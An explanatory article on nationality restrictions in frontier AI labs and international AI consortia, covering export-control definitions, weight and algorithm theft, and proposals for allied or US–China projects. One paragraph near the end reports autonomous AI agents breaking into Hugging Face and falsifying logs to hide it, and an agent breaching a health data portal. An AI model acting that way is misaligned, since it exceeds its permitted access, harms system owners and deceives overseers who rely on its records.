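# Nationality Restrictions in Frontier AI Partnerships and Laboratories

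## What is restricted, and at which levels?

Nationality restrictions in AI are rules that keep certain states, the companies they control, or their citizens out of projects that build the most capable models. Most of the debate over them concerns the United States and China. Frontier labs are the companies and public bodies that train models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The debate arises because these labs hold files and know-how worth billions of dollars, and many of the people who produce them come from a country that the lab's own government treats as a rival for military and political power.

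The labs do not publish the citizenship of their staff, so it is hard to say how many are foreign nationals. The nearest figures, collected in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026), cover the research field as a whole. The think tank MacroPolo found that 38 percent of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences took their first degree in China, and that 72 percent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. These figures are based on where people studied, and some of those people have since become US citizens. Whether that makes a difference depends on the rule.

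### What a lab has that someone could take

The most obvious target for theft is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a closed model, one whose weights the developer keeps private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, points out that the thief can run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. Many of the limits on what a model will help with are also in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version, a risk that *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes.

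Weights are a single large object, which makes them easier to protect. A lab can keep them on a few guarded servers and monitor what leaves, and nobody can memorize them.

They also lose value over time. A stolen copy keeps working, but the head start it gives shrinks as matching the model gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain each year. If that pace holds, a model that costs $300 million in computing to train today would cost about $100 million to match next year and a little over $30 million the year after.

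Algorithmic secrets are harder to define. They are unpublished methods for training or running models more cheaply or better (RAND's term is "algorithmic insights"): a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a technique for improving a model after its main training, or a trick for running it faster. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code and others take a few sentences to explain, but size is a poor guide to value. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It is compact enough that it could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

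Such a secret stays useful for weeks to years, until a better method replaces it or others discover it, either independently or, sometimes, by studying a released model's behaviour. Until then, the holder can apply it to every new model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that obtained this technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made all its own later models much more usable. The rival would have needed computing power, data and capable engineers to use the technique, but an actor without them could still sell such a secret to somebody better equipped.

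Arguments about whom to employ tend to rely more on algorithmic secrets than on weights, because a lab can deny nearly all its staff access to its weights, but the people who invent a method necessarily know it.

Source code lies between the two. It is stored on developers' machines and in shared repositories, and copying it takes a device or a connection because memory alone isn't enough. The categories overlap, since the same training recipe can exist as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads, and a thief needs only one of these. Labs that design their own chips also hold hardware designs, which are useful only to someone who can get the chips made while that generation is still worth making.

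In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage adds product plans, customer data and customers' identities to the list of things a lab must protect, and notes that people change companies all the time and take secrets with them. A product plan can be stated in a sentence and loses most of its value on launch day, while customer data can stay sensitive for much longer. Brundage also mentions distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation transfers capability without anyone copying the weights or entering the building, so a rule about who works at the lab does nothing to stop it.

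### States, companies, people

A consortium is a joint project whose members share the cost, control or results of building a model. If several allied governments form one under an agreement that excludes China, the restriction applies to China as a state. It does not settle whether a Chinese citizen living in a member country may work on the project.

A country's membership in a joint project can still affect its individual researchers' access to information. The Department of Energy's order *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026) governs foreigners' access to unclassified work at the department's sites, including the US national laboratories. Under the order, researchers whose countries formally belong to a joint project, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment, do not need the usual review to receive information that the project generates and its members have agreed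 to share. Researchers from other countries do not get this exemption.

Restrictions on companies usually depend on who owns or controls them. A lab might refuse to sell to, or take money from, any firm whose majority owners are from a rival state, wherever the firm is registered. Such a rule has to mention ownership explicitly, because a test based on place of incorporation can miss these firms. For example, the US arms-export definition of a foreign person, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.63 Foreign person*, includes foreign governments and any company not incorporated or organised to do business in the United States, so it does not cover a Chinese group's American subsidiary.

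A rule aimed at a company can also restrict the people who work for it. *Deemed Export FAQs*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, describes two Indian nationals. One used to work for an Indian organisation on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An American firm may hire this person and need only make the checks it would make for any Indian national. The other is on sabbatical from a listed organisation but still employed by it. Whatever the firm teaches this person counts as a transfer to the employer, so the firm needs a licence even for technology it could otherwise share with Indian nationals without one.

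The clearest American example of a restriction on individuals concerns nuclear weapons. *10 U.S.C. § 6222* forbids the Secretary of Energy to admit citizens or agents of China, Russia, North Korea or Iran to the non-public areas of the weapons laboratories and some related sites. Because the ban covers agents as well as citizens, it would apply to a French citizen working for the Russian government. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Communication to the LANSCE User Community* announced that when the ban began in April 2025, the laboratory would withdraw physical and computer access from citizens of the four countries whom it had already approved.

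A reason for a restriction at one level may not justify a restriction at the next. A government on a consortium's board would see the project's results and vote on what it does. An engineer who left that government's territory at eighteen doesn't see results or vote on the government's behalf just by holding its passport, so excluding the engineer requires further arguments, such as ones about pressure on relatives or about loyalty.

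### Who counts as foreign

Rules about individuals depend on legal statuses that people often confuse. Citizenship is full legal membership of a state. Nationality is the legal tie between a person and a state. For almost everyone it coincides with citizenship, though the United States has a small number of nationals who are not citizens, most of them from American Samoa. A dual national has two nationalities. Permanent residence is the right to live and work in a country indefinitely without being its citizen, and in the United States a green card proves this status. Country of birth stays the same even if a person's citizenship or residence status later changes.

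The US export-control statute, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, applies the term "foreign person" to any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a "protected individual", a group that includes refugees and people with asylum. The Department of Energy's order uses "foreign national" for anyone without US citizenship or nationality. A green-card holder is therefore a foreign national at a national laboratory but not a foreign person under export law.

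Three imagined employees of a lab in California show what follows. Lin is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Zhao is a Chinese citizen with a green card. Chen was born in China and has become an American citizen. Four federal rules apply different tests to them:

- The deemed-export rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, and the Code of Federal Regulations assigns that export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.
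- The weapons-laboratory ban goes by current citizenship, but leaves officials free to admit US citizens and permanent residents.
- The Department of Energy's access order goes by the lack of US citizenship. Berkeley Lab, one of the department's laboratories, tells hosts that visa holders and green-card holders both count as foreign nationals and that naturalised Americans do not.
- A Justice Department rule on transfers of sensitive data abroad counts "any person in the United States" as a U.S. person, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 202.256* gives the citizen of a country of concern who is in the United States as its first example.

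| Rule | Lin (work visa) | Zhao (green card) | Chen (naturalised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed exports | Foreign person; a release counts as an export to China | Not covered | Not covered |
| Weapons-laboratory ban | Barred without a waiver | Not barred | Not barred |
| Energy Department access order | Foreign national; needs approval | Foreign national; needs approval | Exempt |
| Justice Department data rule | U.S. person | U.S. person | U.S. person |

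The rules disagree most visibly about Zhao. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, written for the previous version of the order, explains that green-card holders are included because they do not have US citizenship. The current order's passage on the weapons laboratories is loosely drafted. It repeats the ban for "any citizen" of the four countries and makes no exception there for green-card holders. However, the statute preserves the power to admit permanent residents, and Los Alamos told its users that the ban would not affect permanent residents.

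Chen counts as American in every row, but a manager who went by birthplace would group Chen with Lin and Zhao.

Under some rules, birthplace still matters legally for people who have moved on to a third country. Gao, for example, was born in Shanghai, is now solely a Canadian citizen, and works in California on a visa. The deemed-export rule treats Gao as Canadian because it uses a person's latest citizenship. The Commerce Department's inspector general once recommended using country of birth instead, but the bureau declined, according to an article on Mondaq. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under the arms-export rules, a release to a person counts as an export to every country whose citizenship that person holds or has ever held, so a release to Gao counts as an export to both China and Canada. The Department of Energy's order defines a "national of a Country of Risk" as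 any foreign national who was born in such a country, is its citizen, or works for or represents an organisation based there. Gao qualifies by birth alone, and a Norwegian employed by a university in Beijing would qualify because of their employer.

### Exclusion, graded access and vetting

The bluntest restriction is exclusion, which bars everyone in a category without considering anything else about them. The category can be narrow, like the four nationalities at the weapons laboratories, or very wide. For part of June 2026, the Commerce Department required a licence before a foreign person of any country could use two of Anthropic's models. Some exclusions allow exceptions. The Secretary of Energy can waive the weapons-laboratory ban for an individual, but must submit a certification to Congress at least 30 days ahead. It must state, among other things, that the visit serves national security,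 that the visitor will see no classified or restricted data, and that a background review has found no previously unreported military or intelligence ties.

Under graded access, employees can see only the material their jobs require, whatever their nationality. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade a lab's defences in five steps. In their scheme, graded access begins as an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it and ends with sealed compartments that share no staff. Graded access limits the damage an undetected spy can do, because even a planted employee would see only one compartment. It also makes research harder, since researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

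Vetting examines the individual. Just Security points to a provision of the arms-export rules under which nationality alone does not disqualify a person. In certain cases, an employer may instead screen staff for "substantive contacts" with particular countries, such as regular travel there, continuing dealings with their agents or nationals, or business ties. Vetting can easily be combined with graded access, as Just Security proposes for labs. Most employees would face only a check of legal status and government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including of their finances.

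Real rulebooks combine these restrictions. The Department of Energy's order does not bind a private lab on its own premises, but it shows how much one person's treatment can vary within a single document. Lin cannot work at Los Alamos. To join a Berkeley project on a subject that the department lists as restricted, Lin needs the local field office's agreement to forward the request, a written justification of how the access benefits the United States, an enhanced check by counterintelligence officers, and approval from an under secretary or a delegate. On an unrestricted subject, Lin still fills in a questionnaire and waits for a search of government records, and any approval lasts at most two years. Lin needs no approval for non-sensitive results that the laboratory has already published.

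## Why would a consortium building advanced AI exclude a strategic rival?

The usual argument for keeping a rival state out of a joint AI project has four steps:

1. Advanced AI has military uses, so a state with better AI than its neighbours is more powerful than they are.
2. The members of a project to build it gain access to the model's weights and to the methods behind them.
3. Each member adds people and sites, and any of them can leak.
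4. A rival that learns from the project gains power relative to the other members.

The points about military use, access and leaks apply to Japan as much as to China. On their own, they are reasons to keep a project small or purely national, but not to single out any country. The case for excluding a particular country therefore depends on the claim about relative power. Japan would also grow stronger from what it learned, but the US government doesn't usually see a stronger Japan as a threat.

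The strength of the claim depends on which danger is greater. If the main danger is that another state will use AI to win a war or dictate terms, anything a rival gains harms the other members. But the members benefit from a rival learning to build advanced AI safely if the main danger is a model that nobody can control. Much of the disagreement between the proposals below comes from different views about which danger is greater.

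A consortium can choose how much access its members get. A member state could send questions to a model on another country's servers without receiving the weights. The less members receive, the less a rival gains by joining, so an argument against admitting China to a project that shares its weights may not apply to one that withholds them.

### An allied project without China

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposes a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership" that would train frontier models. Its member states would be the United States and allied liberal democracies: Britain, EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Belfield also names the chip suppliers Nvidia, ASML and TSMC as possible partners, along with Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

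Much of the case for including allies is financial. In 2024, Belfield put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million and expected it to reach $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, with the computing cluster costing roughly ten times as much as the run. Allies could share that cost. They also control things the United States needs, above all the chip supply chain, which runs through ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan. Britain and Canada have AI researchers and long-standing intelligence ties with Washington, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap power.

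The members would start with a pilot. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build one cluster and train one model. If that went well, they would repeat this at a larger scale every year or two. They could eventually draw in the private labs by arranging for the project to get the newest chips first. The clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions as well. It would notify or consult the other members, who could object or leave.

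Belfield would exclude China from the consortium, calling a joint US–China project "neither feasible nor desirable". Belfield argues that frontier AI matters far more to national security than the science that rivals have pursued together, and that the risk of espionage and model theft would be very high. Belfield thinks the same risk rules out inviting China to join later.

Espionage is a concern if China is a partial member, entitled to only some results, because its staff might get access to the rest. A full member would co-own the model and have no need to steal it, so the objection to full membership has to be the earlier one about relative power, that China would have the model at all.

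Belfield gives few reasons for judging a joint project infeasible, but recent politics supports that judgement. After meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead in AI and would not share its lead. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

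### CERN, the space station or a fighter jet?

People who want a joint AI project often call it a "CERN for AI", after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. The comparison is mainly about cost. Particle accelerators outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries, so governments pooled their funds. People also often cite the International Space Station and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France.

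The International Space Station, ITER and CERN have all brought rivals together. The United States and Russia are partners in the space station, and ITER's seven members include both countries and China. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and commits the laboratory to publishing its results or otherwise making them available. A rival gains little relative power from a laboratory that publishes what it finds, so CERN has little need to restrict who takes part.

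Even these projects exclude some countries. China has never been a partner in the space station, and CERN let its cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. They can also be slow. ITER is nine years behind schedule, and private fusion companies are on track to overtake it, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Unlike particle physics, a frontier AI project could not absorb such a delay, because the head start that a model gives shrinks within months.

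Belfield prefers to compare the allied project with the F-35 fighter programme. The United States leads it, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies including Britain, Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway share the cost. Partners fall into three tiers according to how much they pay, and the tier affects how much technology they receive, whether their companies can bid for subcontracts and how early they get the aircraft. Belfield also points out that the programme is notorious for running late and over budget.

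Turkey's removal from the F-35 programme shows how partners may treat a member they no longer trust. Turkey was a junior partner that made parts for the jet. The United States removed it in July 2019, after it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system, the S-400. The White House said that Russia would use the system to learn about the jet's capabilities. Turkey was a NATO ally that nobody had classed as a rival, so a rule that only listed rival states would not have addressed the worry about what a rival might learn through it.

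Turkey's removal also worked partly because the product was an aircraft, and Turkey's first jets stayed in the United States. A consortium that had already given a member a copy of a model's weights could expel the member but could never be sure of getting every copy back.

Frontier AI looks more like the F-35 than like CERN on the question of whom to exclude, because it has direct military value and its developers keep their methods secret. The comparison is imperfect because anyone who holds a model's weights has the complete product and can copy it, whereas an air force can fly the F-35 for decades without learning how to build one. Most uses of AI are also commercial, while a fighter has only one kind of customer.

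*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a commercial precedent: Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to all the inventions and technical data.

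The voting rules gave the United States a majority but required it to win support from other members for important decisions. It began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never drop below 50.5 percent under the first agreements. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 percent between them, so it needed some European votes. The United States gave up much of this control in 1973, when new agreements capped its share at 40 percent.

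Intelsat's founders had committed to a single system open to all states, so no rule kept the Soviet Union out. The United States held a majority of the votes, which was probably enough to deter the Soviet Union from joining. It built its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971, which stayed small. A project can therefore be strategically important and share its technology among its members without formally banning a rival.

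In *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, Forethought acknowledges that AGI would have more important military applications than communications satellites did. This matters for exclusion because civilian and military uses of a general-purpose model are much harder to separate. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so sharing the civilian technology did not mean sharing the military one. A reader commenting on the forum version of the report thought that a multilateral project would find it hard or impossible to stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make the project undesirable.

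### Ranking the alternatives

Belfield also compares the allied project with a purely national one and with private development, ranking them on seven properties.

| Property | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | National | Allied | Private |
| Legitimate | Allied | National | Private |
| Safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful | Allied | Private | National |
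| Not prone to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

"Legitimate" means people widely accept the project as fair and it spreads its benefits broadly. "Safe" means nobody deploys a model before rigorous tests have shown it to be safe. A non-adversarial project avoids a harmful race, and a peaceful one avoids provoking a conflict.

In the security row, Belfield ranks the national project first, because a single government can impose strict rules on staff, buildings and networks, and the allied project second. Belfield accepts less security in return for the allies' money and chips and a project that other countries find less frightening. Anyone who argues for excluding China on security grounds therefore has to explain why the same grounds don't exclude everyone else, and the answer is again that the allies are not rivals.

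The allied project has the best total rank, but the size of its lead depends on how the rows are counted. Adding up the ranks, with 1 for first place and 3 for third, gives it 10 and the other two projects 16 each. But three of the rows (non-adversarial, peaceful and not prone to misuse) have identical rankings, and in all three the national project comes last largely because of what one state might do with AI on its own. Counting them as one row gives 8 for the allied project, 10 for the national and 12 for the private. Adding ranks also handles feasibility poorly, because a project that never happens can't be safe or peaceful.

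Several of the ranks also depend on details that the plan leaves open. Belfield describes two ways of giving members access to the finished model. Users everywhere could send their queries to the project's own servers, or the project could transfer the weights to licensed organisations in each member country, much as an enrichment plant ships fuel to nuclear power stations. The allied project might be almost as secure as a national one if it used central servers in the United States under American guard. If eight or ten countries held copies of the weights, it would not obviously be more secure than a well-defended company.

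The high ranks for legitimacy and resistance to misuse depend on the allies being able to restrain the United States, even though Belfield expects it to make the decisions. The allies' leverage would be the threat to leave. That threat is serious from the Netherlands or Taiwan, because of their roles in chip production, but weaker from a member that mainly contributes money.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on computing power continuing to drive progress, and would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a great deal. Algorithms have been improving so quickly that an outsider can match last year's model for a fraction of the cost. The most advanced models may still get more expensive, because labs can spend the savings on larger ones, but excluding a rival then gives the consortium only a temporary lead.

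Belfield states that the comparison is of Western projects, and the table includes none with China. By Belfield's definitions, a joint project with China might well rank first on the non-adversarial and peaceful rows and last on security and feasibility. Its legitimacy would be disputed, since more of the world's population would have a government taking part but one of the leading governments would not be democratic. The ranking therefore supports working with allies over working alone, but it doesn't show whether China should be excluded.

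### Proposals that need the rival inside

Some proposals would fail without China. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe a secure facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They call the consortium "exclusive" because of this monopoly, not because it would restrict membership. The United States and China could champion it together, and the founders would promise early on that every other country could take part.

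The proposal favors broad membership because the consortium's monopoly depends on a worldwide ban. Member states would forbid anyone but the consortium to run a training job above 10^24 calculations, and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. If China stayed outside and ignored the ban, the members would only have stopped their own companies from competing with China.

Hausenloy and colleagues also want the facility to be among the most secure on Earth. They suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. The facility's sensitive systems would have no connection to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison for revealing classified information.

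This is in tension with open membership, and Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that inclusion may come at the expense of security. They propose letting many countries join the ban but only a few people join the most advanced research. Researchers would be selected based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security and international representation. The paper does not specify whether ties to the Chinese government would disqualify a researcher, or whether ties to the Pentagon would disqualify an American. China could therefore belong to the consortium and still have its scientists kept out of the laboratory.

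A more recent proposal would avoid the problem by halting work towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards such AI as a likely cause of human extinction. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement.

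The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would have covered the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about four times the limit to train. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Members would also restrict research into better algorithms and check compliance through inspections, intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers.

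Scher and colleagues want China in the agreement because they think a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. States that refused to sign would face export controls, sanctions and, if they kept going, action to disrupt their projects. So this plan also excludes some countries, based on whether they accept the limits.

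The argument for exclusion hardly applies to a treaty of this kind, because the members would share restrictions, not a model. It still applies in part to the inspections, since inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues accept that verification could leak sensitive information. They also accept that the agreement would give up the American lead in AI, and that neither government currently has the will to sign it. Losing the lead matters little to someone who expects extinction, but it is the worst part of the plan for someone who mainly fears Chinese military power.

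Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes leaving China out at first but encouraging it to join later. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, together with countries essential to making chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The paper presumes that Washington would refuse to accept China as a founder. The proposal also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

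A country that joined later, such as China, could buy shares, and it would get a board seat and a vote if it held more than 1 percent of the investment. It would not control the model, because the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes and major decisions would also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The project would encrypt the weights, if that proves technically possible, and give each founder a part of them, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Forethought designed this safeguard mainly to stop the United States from seizing the project, but it would also make admitting a rival safer, since a board seat would not come with a copy of the model.

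Countries that stayed out but agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap, restricted access to the project's models, a share of the equity and a promise that the members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that kept training them would lose all AI-related trade. Forethought presents the note as unfinished and expects many of its details to be wrong, but it is useful here because it shows the range of positions between full partner and excluded enemy.

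### Racing, sabotage and legitimacy

Critics of exclusion worry that China would race harder if it were shut out. Forethought lists this as a drawback of its own plan, which is less likely to include China than a project run by the United Nations and so could lead to racing or conflict. Belfield replies that an alliance of all the leading chip-producing countries would be so far ahead that it could slow down and spend time on security and testing.

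Whether that reply works depends on the size of the lead. Scher and colleagues estimated it at about six months in 2025, while Trump claimed at least a year in September 2026. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. A rival that believes this has a strong reason to hurry, and a consortium with a six-month lead can't spend a year on safety tests and stay ahead.

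Admitting China would not necessarily end the race either. The race would end only if China stopped its own frontier projects when it joined and the other members could verify that it had. If China took part in the consortium while running a secret programme at home, it would learn from both. Verification matters more than membership, and a treaty could provide it without a joint laboratory.

Exclusion might also invite sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI, its rivals will damage the project before it succeeds, using anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and says it already describes relations between the AI superpowers. Chinese leaders could see a consortium of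 America and its allies as a similar bid for dominance, even though it is less unilateral than a national project.

Belfield argues that including allies makes a project less frightening. A single leader could secretly decide to use advanced AI for a surprise attack, but would find it much harder to persuade several governments and companies to agree. The partners would also have to tell one another when a training run would start and how much computing it would use. They could share some of that information with China, along with edited versions of their risk assessments. This is plausible up to a point, but China would have to believe that the edited versions were honest.

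The threat of sabotage is a shaky basis for stability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that it risks military escalation and would probably slow the most advanced AI projects only temporarily. Strong security protects a consortium's model from theft, but the paper also notes that if a project becomes very hard to hack or sabotage, a rival can threaten it only with missiles, which is far more dangerous.

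None of this clearly favours letting China in. Bucknall and colleagues point out that joint work gives a hostile partner chances to cause harm, for example by planting hidden weaknesses in shared systems. A member of the consortium would be better placed to sabotage it than an outsider. The sabotage argument does support giving the excluded state some assurance about what the project is doing.

One objection is that the consortium would lack legitimacy because a small group of rich countries would be making decisions for everyone. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to put any international check on AGI. It thinks a United Nations project would be more legitimate, but would also be harder to set up, involve more concessions to authoritarian governments, and could stall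 in the Security Council.

This objection applies to far more than the exclusion of China. India, Brazil and Nigeria are also missing from the founders, and nobody calls them strategic rivals of the United States. Admitting China alone would do little for them. A share of the benefits would help more, and the project can offer that to non-members without giving them the model weights.

### What rivals can share without sharing models

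A state outside the consortium can still work with its members on safety. Bucknall and colleagues consider the risks of such cooperation between rivals. Joint research might make AI everywhere more capable, including in dangerous ways, because some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also improve a model's performance. It might help the rival more than the consortium's members. It might also expose secrets about other technology, such as the weak points of a power grid, or give a hostile partner an opportunity for sabotage.

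Bucknall and colleagues then apply these risks to several kinds of work, and judge verification methods favourably. A tool that confirms how much computing a training run used does not improve anyone's AI. Its developers could still hide a flaw in it that lets their own side cheat, so the researchers suggest developing such tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. Inspectors might also learn details of a data centre's hardware and defences. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory to observe military activity, dealt with a similar worry by allowing only certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

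Shared protocols are another promising area for cooperation, because they mostly consist of what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident or on what a company's safety framework should contain. They could even develop common standards for protecting model weights, as countries have done for encryption, while each keeps its own defences secret. The main risk is that governments and companies tend to push for standards that favour themselves.

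Sharing infrastructure is harder, because software that speeds up safety research can also speed up other AI research. Tests of dangerous capabilities are also harder to share. To check whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, the testers need to know which information is dangerous, and governments keep much of that secret. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in either area.

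The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on some nuclear technology during the Cold War. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. An accidental detonation would have been a disaster for both countries, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. The two countries later tested methods of nuclear verification together. The main premise of the argument for exclusion is that a rival's gain is the other side's loss, and that was not true in these cases.

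The US and Chinese governments have begun to try something similar with AI. At the September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which describes "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is short for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese foreign ministry described the deal in similar terms but kept the word "AI".

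The channel might be used to explain accidents like two recent ones. VOA reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

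The two governments have not settled the details of how the channel would work. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first need rules requiring its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor who asked whether a stolen model would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

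The American plans went a little beyond a hotline. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release. Much of that would fall under shared protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable work for rivals. The exchange would become riskier if the two sides compared the tests themselves, especially those for weapons.

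Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to the Chinese state media report *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting also mentioned a pledge to cooperate more on AI, but *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) reported no major breakthrough. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had issued new rules restricting remote access to advanced chips.

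## Which AI partnerships already exclude rivals, and by what rule?

Several working AI partnerships already have rules about who can take part, though the allied consortium that Belfield proposes does not exist. Some of these rules depend on a person's citizenship, and others on who controls an organisation or where it is based. In one case, a company simply picked the participants.

### The Genesis Mission

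The Genesis Mission is a US government programme to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which compares it to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is to use its supercomputers and the government's scientific data to train models and AI agents for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and microelectronics. Because these models are specialised, the programme does not compete directly with the frontier labs.

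Outside organisations can join the Genesis Mission Consortium, through which partners had committed more than $800 million by July 2026, according to the Department of Energy (2026). They can also compete for and win research money without joining the consortium.

The executive order describes a race for global dominance in AI but doesn't bar any nationality. It tells the Secretary of Energy to ensure the "highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators, and to make outsiders comply with export controls. It also asks the president's science adviser to look for opportunities to collaborate internationally. The specific restrictions are in the Department of Energy's funding terms for research teams.

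At first these terms were fairly open. The Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), last updated in April, covers a funding round of about $294 million, mostly for nine-month projects costing $500,000 to $750,000. Project leaders and team members did not have to be US citizens or permanent residents and needed only the legal right to work where the project took place. A foreign institution could join a team but not lead it, and the department advised applicants to show in detail that no potential American partner had the same skills and resources.

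The model contract that followed in July is stricter about organisations. The Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) bars foreign entities from receiving an award or a share of one unless the department grants a waiver, which it may do "in limited circumstances". A German university that could have joined a team in April by showing it had rare skills would now also need a waiver.

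A separate article covers "foreign countries of concern": China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Belarus and any others that the Secretary of State or the department designates. The recipient, its parent company and the members of its project team must not be incorporated solely in such a country, and the country must not own, control or direct them. This article has no waiver. A recipient must tell the department immediately if its ownership changes during the project in a way that gives such a country more control. The department can change the list of countries without the recipient's consent.

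The two articles apply to different organisations. The American subsidiary of a Chinese state-owned company is not a foreign entity, because it is incorporated in the United States, but the second article bars it. A subsidiary of a private Chinese company is a harder case, because the contract refers to ownership or control by the country, and a private company is not the Chinese state. The department could still bar the subsidiary by finding that it is "subject to the direction of" Beijing. The contract sets no minimum percentage for ownership, so a lot depends on how the official interprets it.

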